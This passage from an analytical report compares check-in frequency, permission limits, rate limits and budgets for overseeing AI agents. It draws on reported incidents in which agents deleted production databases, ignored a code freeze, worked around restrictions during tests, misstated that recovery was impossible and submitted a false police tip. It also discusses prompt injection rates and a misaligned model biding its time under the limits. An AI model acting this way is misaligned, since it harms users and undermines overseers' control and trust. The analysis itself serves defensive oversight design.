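Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records. The site had marked it as spam, and it had never reached them.

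Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, all with minimal real-world effect so far. Most of the actions were what the company calls persistence, in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping, much as OpenAI's long-running model did. The false tip looks different because the model's task was to act on live web pages, and it acted on one where it should not have.

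Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That will prevent more false tips but rules out any internal test that needs a real website. Letting the model fill in forms but not submit them would probably have prevented this false tip while ruling out fewer tests.

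An approval prompt might have worked as well. A murder tip in plain English is much easier to judge than a line of code, and the people in Yan's experiment, who read plain descriptions, blocked about 60% of overreaching actions. But a test that visits random web pages automatically is useful partly because nobody has to watch it.

### The incidents compared

The last two columns of the table are judgements based on the published accounts. The check-in column covers only scheduled check-ins, because an approval prompt could in principle have stopped any of these actions.

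| Incident | How fast the harm occurred | Did the agent's access allow it? | Could anyone undo it? | How long it went unnoticed | Would a scheduled check-in have stopped it? | Would a smaller action space have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Seconds, according to the agent | Yes, but instructions forbade it | Yes, by rollback | Apparently not long | No | Yes, with no access to the live database |
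| Amazon, December 2025 (cause disputed) | Unknown; the outage reportedly lasted 13 hours | Yes, through a role that was too broad | Yes, service returned | Unknown | Probably not | Yes, with a narrower role |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Nine seconds | Yes, through a credential that was too broad | Yes, after more than a day | Minutes | No | Yes, with a narrower credential |
| Anthropic's four test incidents, from January 2026 | During runs of 10 to 34 hours | Yes, through a misconfiguration | Not the exposure of data; unknown for the deleted records | Up to about seven months | Possibly, if the reviewer recognised the systems as real | Yes, with the planned isolation |
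| Philadelphia tip, July 2026 | At once, on submission | Yes | It never reached the police | Up to 81 days | No, but it could have led to an earlier correction | Yes, with no right to submit forms |

Lemkin and PocketOS both got their deleted databases back, partly through luck. Lemkin's agent had told him that recovery was impossible, and PocketOS went more than a day without knowing whether its data still existed. A company should not count on recovery when it estimates *L*, the cost of an irreversible problem. Leaked data is harder to deal with than deleted data, because restoring a backup does not take information away from someone who has seen it.

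### Harm in seconds

Scheduled check-ins would have been almost useless against the PocketOS deletion. If a person checked every five minutes, the chance of a check falling within the nine seconds the deletion took would be 3%, and the person would still have to understand the command and stop it in time. Such losses make up the irreversible part of the cost model, which does not depend on the time between check-ins.

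The remaining options are to require a check before the action or to withhold the permission. A prompt would have given PocketOS a chance to stop the action, but perhaps not a good one, because the request identified the database only by a string of letters and numbers and didn't show that a business depended on it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even though those were easier to recognise. At Amazon, the service interruption happened even though Kiro's default was to ask before acting, but nobody has published whether that default was on or what the engineer saw.

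Removing permissions looks much better in these cases, mainly because the agents had access that their work did not require. PocketOS's agent was not supposed to manage the live database. Masad wrote that an agent in development should never have been able to delete live data. Narrower access would have taken these companies little more than the time to set it up. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process made this harder, because it left unclear which kind of credential to choose, and the easiest choice gave too much access.

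Instructions are a weaker substitute for limits on what an agent can do, because the agent can still disobey them. Replit's agent ignored an instruction to freeze changes. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue its attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, so clear wording helps, but it doesn't make the attack impossible.

### Harm over weeks and months

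Regular review helps more when nobody notices the harm. Suppose Anthropic had reviewed every record once a week and each review had a 50% chance of catching a given problem. By the formula for mean time to detection, problems would have lasted 10.5 days on average, compared with several months for the January incident.

Earlier detection would have let the affected organisations change their passwords and close the weaknesses sooner, though it would not have reversed the break-ins. It might also have prevented the later incidents. All four incidents happened in tests from the same partner, with internet access open when it should have been closed. If someone had noticed the January run in February, Anthropic could have checked the partner's other tests before any of the six later runs.

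In the cost model, the misconfiguration is the ongoing problem and each break-in is part of the damage it causes. A review cannot undo an irreversible action, but it can find the faulty permission that would allow the next one. Likewise, an engineer who learns on Monday that the billing agent emailed the wrong customers can take away its access to bulk email before Tuesday. The model's division between irreversible and ongoing problems can obscure this use of check-ins.

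The reviews can be partly automated. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and a Claude model then examined the 9.2 million flagged records. This review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Even a much smaller weekly search could have caught the problem early, although Anthropic's first attempt shows that a search can miss an incident if it leaves out the relevant records.

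### What incident records leave out

In every row of the table, a smaller action space would have prevented the harm. This is weaker evidence for restrictions than it appears, because an agent can cause an incident only if it is able to take the harmful action, so removing some permission would always have stopped it. The record also omits the thousands of times an agent used the same permission to do something useful, so it cannot show whether a restriction would have been worth the lost usefulness. The case for restrictions is strong at PocketOS because the agent did not need the access, and weaker in the UK AI Security Institute's tests because internet access served a purpose.

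Incident records also leave out harms that were prevented. In May 2026, danniel-porto (2026) complained on Railway's support forum, in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, that the company's built-in agent had erased a database. An automated reply pointed out that the agent had only proposed the deletion. The user's screenshots showed it as discarded, so it had never taken effect. Railway's agent stages destructive changes for a person to review, and the case became public only because the user misunderstood this. Nobody knows how many deletions such checks have stopped, so a catch rate cannot be calculated from incident records.

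Some harms get no attention. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported that the agent had deleted a disk with about 400 MB of database backups while looking into a connection error. The post received no replies, and there is no independent confirmation of what happened. PocketOS had a similar loss, which became international news after its founder described it on social media.

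Quiet harms are probably the most underrepresented. A company notices at once when its database disappears, but the organisations in Anthropic's tests did not notice the intrusions, and the Philadelphia police did not notice the tip. These cases became public because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. A company that never searches will have fewer known incidents. Amazon's interruption became public through its employees and would presumably have stayed unknown without them, since no customer had asked about it.

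A rough calculation shows how much uneven publicity could skew the table. Three of its five cases, or 60%, are sudden failures (Replit, Amazon and PocketOS), and the other two are quieter. If half of all sudden failures become public but only 5% of quiet ones do, the three sudden failures represent six real cases and the two quiet ones represent 40. The true share of sudden failures would then be 13%. If only 1% of quiet cases became public, it would be 3%.

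In the billing example, the restriction works better than a shorter interval between check-ins when more than about 7% of problems are immediate and irreversible. If sudden failures correspond to that share, the restriction is better under the first assumption, and more frequent check-ins are better under the second. The table is not enough to determine which assumption is closer to the truth. A company that based its limits on news reports would tend to put too little effort into review.

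Records that include the runs in which nothing went wrong are more useful. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 and the institute's nine in 43 are among the few published figures of this kind. Their rates differ by a factor of about 5,000 because the tests, models and access differed, and possibly the definitions of an incident too. Neither rate is much help in estimating how often incidents happen in ordinary work, because the models were told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. The company using the billing agent would do better to keep its own log of every blocked action, rejected request and reversed change, along with the total number of actions the agent took.

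## Combining the two limits

A company can set the two limits differently for different actions. For example, it can let its agent edit code all afternoon without a check-in, require approval before the agent emails customers, and give it no way to delete the customer database. Most designs that combine the two limits sort actions roughly this way, by whether anyone can undo them.

### Sorting actions by reversibility

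The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the software company Dayos combined the two limits for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Before turning the agent on, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

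| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them without an engineer, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 30% | Updates to accounting categories, failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Live deployments, security changes | Nothing |

A password reset is only partly reversible, though Dayos counts it as fully reversible. Dayos can change the password again, but if the agent gave the new password to an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor has already read. The case study gives no error rates for any of the three groups.

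A reversible action can also do lasting harm if nobody notices it. Malhotra (2026), in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, gives an example from software testing at Anthropic. An agent may turn a skipped test back on by itself, because if that was a mistake, the test visibly fails. Only a person may skip a test, because a wrong skip, though just as easy to reverse, can let a bug reach the live product while every check still passes.

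Shi and DiFranzo would add check-ins where the agent is very uncertain or where its action affects people other than the user. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes the more modest argument that payments, deletions and outside messages don't all need the same oversight, but someone should explicitly decide how much each gets. Reviewers may find this difficult. Turan found only moderate agreement between people who labelled 125 agent actions by risk (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

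Sorting greatly reduces the number of approvals. In Anthropic's usage records, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, the billing agent, which takes 240 actions an hour, would trigger about two prompts an hour and need more than a day of continuous work to reach 50. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands, but even fresh testers refused only about 17%. The company should therefore rely on approval only for losses it could survive, and withhold permission for anything worse.

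### Budgets and rate limits

A rate limit caps how many times an agent may do something in a given period. Together with check-ins, it puts a ceiling on damage. If check-ins come every *T* hours, the agent may take *r* actions of some kind per hour, and no such action can cost more than *h* dollars, then the damage between two check-ins is at most

*T* × *r* × *h*.

Suppose the billing agent can refund up to $50 at a time without approval. At four actions a minute, it could make 240 refunds an hour. The most it could give away between check-ins is:

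| | Check-in every hour | Check-in every eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| No rate limit | $12,000 | $96,000 |
| Ten refunds an hour | $500 | $4,000 |

The company would have to check in every two and a half minutes to achieve the $500 ceiling with check-ins alone. If each check-in took three minutes, the agent would spend more than half its time waiting. The rate limit would cause far less delay. If legitimate refunds come up at random, averaging five an hour, the agent would need to issue more than ten in only 1.4% of hours, and a few customers would then get their money an hour late.

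This ceiling covers only one interval. If the reviewer misses the problem, the agent can give away another $500 before the next check-in. The ceiling also depends on how the software counts refunds. If the count resets on the hour and check-ins fall on the half hour, the agent can make 20 refunds between two check-ins. Counting refunds over the previous 60 minutes avoids this.

The formula is of little use when *h* is very large. A limit on the number of deletions would not have protected PocketOS, which lost its database in a single deletion. Similarly, one call can email ten thousand customers, so the company should count recipients instead of calls.

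Malhotra describes an agent that accidentally deleted about 200 computing jobs in 90 seconds, affecting some 20 engineers. The agent was using his credentials to delete jobs that seemed unneeded, but one step of its command returned nothing, which removed the filter and made the command match every job. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions.

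A neighbouring team has since capped deletions per hour for each type of resource in each part of the system. Engineers can override the cap, but the override does not work in an agent's session. Malhotra prefers this to removing the agent's permission to delete, because the agent will eventually have a legitimate reason to delete something, and a person will end up pressing Enter for it.

A budget can also be a fixed total that does not refill. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs samples through a laboratory instrument. A person approves each series of experiments once, including the method, the candidate samples and the number of injections. The agent then works alone within that budget, though a person can withdraw its permission at any time. The maximum damage does not depend on the time between checks, because the agent must stop once it has used up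 its budget.

### Permissions that expire

The engineer could combine the two limits by letting the billing agent delete test invoices for one hour. After that, the agent can continue its other work, but it cannot delete anything until someone renews the permission.

Permissions that expire unless someone renews them are safer than scheduled check-ins when people forget. If a reviewer misses a check-in and the agent keeps running, it can still do everything it could do before, whereas a missed renewal leaves it with fewer permissions.

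IMDA recommends permissions that last for a set time or a single session. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, issues its payroll agent a new authorisation for each monthly run. Each authorisation specifies which employee records the agent may use and the largest sum it may transfer.

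The benefit of expiring permissions depends on when problems occur. If the billing agent can send bulk email and delete data for only one hour in eight, and problems occur at random times, the expected irreversible loss falls from $30 an hour to $3.75. But an agent is most likely to delete the wrong thing during a task that involves deletion, when the permission has to be active. Expiry probably helps more against prompt injection, and against old credentials like the stored one that the agent used at PocketOS. It can also leave a job half done if the permission runs out at the wrong moment.

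### Backups and undo

A chance to undo an action, such as Railway's 48-hour window for restoring deleted data, helps only if someone checks the action before time runs out. If the billing agent's emails wait in an outbox for two hours, hourly check-ins give a reviewer two chances to stop a bad one. With check-ins every four hours, half the emails go out before anyone looks. The time available to undo an action should therefore be at least as long as the interval between check-ins. Customers get their emails two hours later, but the agent can keep working.

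Backups limit a loss to whatever changed since the last copy. If the company copies its customer database every six hours, a deletion destroys three hours of data on average, and the company also has to handle the outage. The copies should be somewhere the agent cannot reach.

Malhotra suggests basing an agent's freedom on whether it can restore the previous state by itself and how bad a wrong action would be. In one of his examples, an agent can turn a new feature on and off for the company's own staff, but releasing it to customers requires a separate credential that the agent does not have.

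### GitHub's agentic workflows

GitHub, which hosts code repositories, combines many of these measures in its agentic workflows. These start an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* lists the main settings:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Read-only | The agent cannot change the repository directly |
| Output caps | One per run for high-risk operations, by default | The agent cannot start many other agents or workflows |
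| Timeout | 20 minutes, by default | The agent's run ends |
| Stop date | Set by the user, for example after 48 hours | No new runs start |
| Built-in delay | Five or ten seconds between high-risk operations | The agent cannot start many in a burst |
| Manual approval | Optional | A person must approve sensitive operations |

Suppose a bug report about duplicate invoices starts the agent. It reads the code with its read-only token. To post a comment or assign the bug to another agent, it has to send a request to a separate system, which validates it and applies the cap. The run ends after at most 20 minutes. After the stop date, new bug reports no longer start the agent.

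The caps prevent agents from multiplying. If each agent could start three more, the fifth round would contain 243 agents, but with a cap of one it contains only one.

Nobody examines the work when the timeout expires, so it does not count as a check-in, and someone still has to read the results. The defaults also leave gaps. Manual approval is optional, and so is a limit on how often each user can start a workflow. That limit exempts people with write access unless the company changes it. GitHub advises starting with strict limits and loosening them as needed.

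### When too many actions need review

Even after a company combines the limits, its reviewers may still see too many harmless requests. OpenAI advises Codex users in this position to "fix the boundary first" instead of teaching the automated reviewer to keep approving routine actions. For example, users might let the agent write to one more folder or run one specific test command without asking. OpenAI warns against broad rules, such as allowing any Python command, because they often remove the boundary.

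Following this advice gives the agent a slightly larger action space in exchange for fewer check-ins. If a harmless folder causes ten approval prompts an hour, at the earlier estimate of 56 cents each, adding it to the sandbox saves $5.60 an hour, which is more than the billing company spends on its hourly check-in.

*ToolFence* (2026) tested a system in which fixed rules approve the actions a task plainly needs and a model reviews the exceptions. In prompt injection tests with Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time with no protection, 7.0% when a model reviewed every action, and 5.1% with the combined system. The combined system needed about a third as many reviews as reviewing every action, and the agent completed slightly more tasks under attack, 44.3% compared with 42.0%.

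Enforced boundaries also catch attacks that an approval step misses. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested software that allows or refuses each action before it runs. Adding a sandbox cut the attack success rate from 30.8% to 7.7% on a set of 313 cases. The full system wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. These results come from a model of how the sandbox behaves. The real sandbox gave a similar overall rate, but its results on individual cases often differed from the model's.

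### Autonomy that an agent earns

A company can also loosen its limits as an agent builds up a good record. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, proposes reducing supervision only after a system has completed enough operations, typically hundreds, without an incident. Under this proposal, an incident automatically restores the stricter limits until people have found the cause and verified the fix.

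Hundreds of successes provide little evidence about rare problems. At the rate assumed earlier, the billing agent has one problem every 50 hours, or one in 12,000 actions. It would have a 97.5% chance of completing 300 actions without a problem, so it would almost certainly be given more freedom whether or not it deserved it.

As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that problems are rarer than one in 12,000 actions, the company would need 36,000 actions without a problem, or 150 hours of work. Those actions should resemble the ones the agent will take with less supervision, because a perfect record of editing code is poor evidence that the agent will send email safely. The count should restart when the model changes. Someone also has to check the work, or unnoticed problems will count as successes.

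### Matching the limits to the four causes

*Overeager actions* are hard to prevent with fixed rules, because the agent may need the same permission for legitimate work. An agent that deletes a colleague's files may also need to delete its own. Requiring approval before the action is especially useful here, because a human or automated reviewer can compare the action with the user's request. Expiring permissions also help by removing access left over from an earlier task.

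Rate limits and undo work well against honest mistakes. People will often notice the mistake because the agent is not hiding anything, and the size of the loss depends on how much the agent did before then. Approval is less reliable, since the reviewer may share the agent's false belief. Regular check-ins are the best defence against slower mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis of the duplicate invoices.

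Prompt injection calls mainly for restrictions, because they hold even if the agent obeys the attacker, while scheduled check-ins often come too late. The company should also assume that an attacker will use the whole budget, such as ten refunds of exactly $50 in an hour, even though mistakes alone would rarely use that much.

A *misaligned model* calls for the same restrictions, along with check-ins at random times and reviews of the complete record. Such a model could stay within every rate limit and still do a little harm in each interval. At $500 an hour, refund losses would exceed $4 million in a year of continuous running. Earned autonomy is a poor safeguard here, because the model could behave well until the company relaxed its limits.

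### What official guidance asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. It does not specify how often people should check the systems, nor does it require a smaller action space. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before relying on other controls. This slightly favours restricting what agents may do, but the Act does not explicitly rank the two limits.

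These duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation that postponed them came into force on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

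Even then, Article 14 may not cover the billing agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

Singapore's IMDA asks for both limits in its framework and comes closer to ranking them. It tells organisations to prefer limits that software enforces, and to add monitoring or human review where the limits are less reliable. It also asks for human approval of high-stakes and irreversible actions. It considers continuous human oversight of every agent impractical at scale, and suggests watching for reviewers who rarely reject anything or answer very quickly.

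Singapore also hosted an international meeting on AI safety in May 2026. The consensus report that followed, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes minimal permissions and human oversight among ten unranked principles for managing agents. It describes minimal permissions as one of the clearest areas of agreement, and acknowledges that having people approve every action is already becoming hard to sustain. It favours human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible the action is, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable.

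### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary both the frequency of check-ins and the agent's permissions on the same tasks. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also found no systematic account of how designers can adjust either one.

The closest experiments each varied only one of the two limits. Zhou and colleagues changed when users confirmed an agent's work, while Davidovich and colleagues tested more than one level of permissions. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, completed 71.9% of tasks without restrictions, 56.6% without administrator rights and 53.9% under the full set of restrictions. Losing administrator rights accounted for most of this model's drop.

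The three designs Yan compared differ in several ways at once. The standing rules did little to limit what the agent could do, because participants mostly chose to decide case by case.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tests every combination of three conditions: whether the agent is under pressure, whether it has lost sight of its original prohibitions, and whether an unsafe tool is available. A similar experiment could test the two limits together by combining two check-in intervals with two sets of permissions.

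At realistic problem rates, the experiment would need about 2,400 hours of agent work in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one problem every 50 hours to one every 100. Researchers could shorten it by choosing tasks on which agents often go wrong, but the results would then be less informative about ordinary use. Either version could test the cost model's prediction that check-ins become less valuable once restrictions have reduced the damage an ongoing problem can do.
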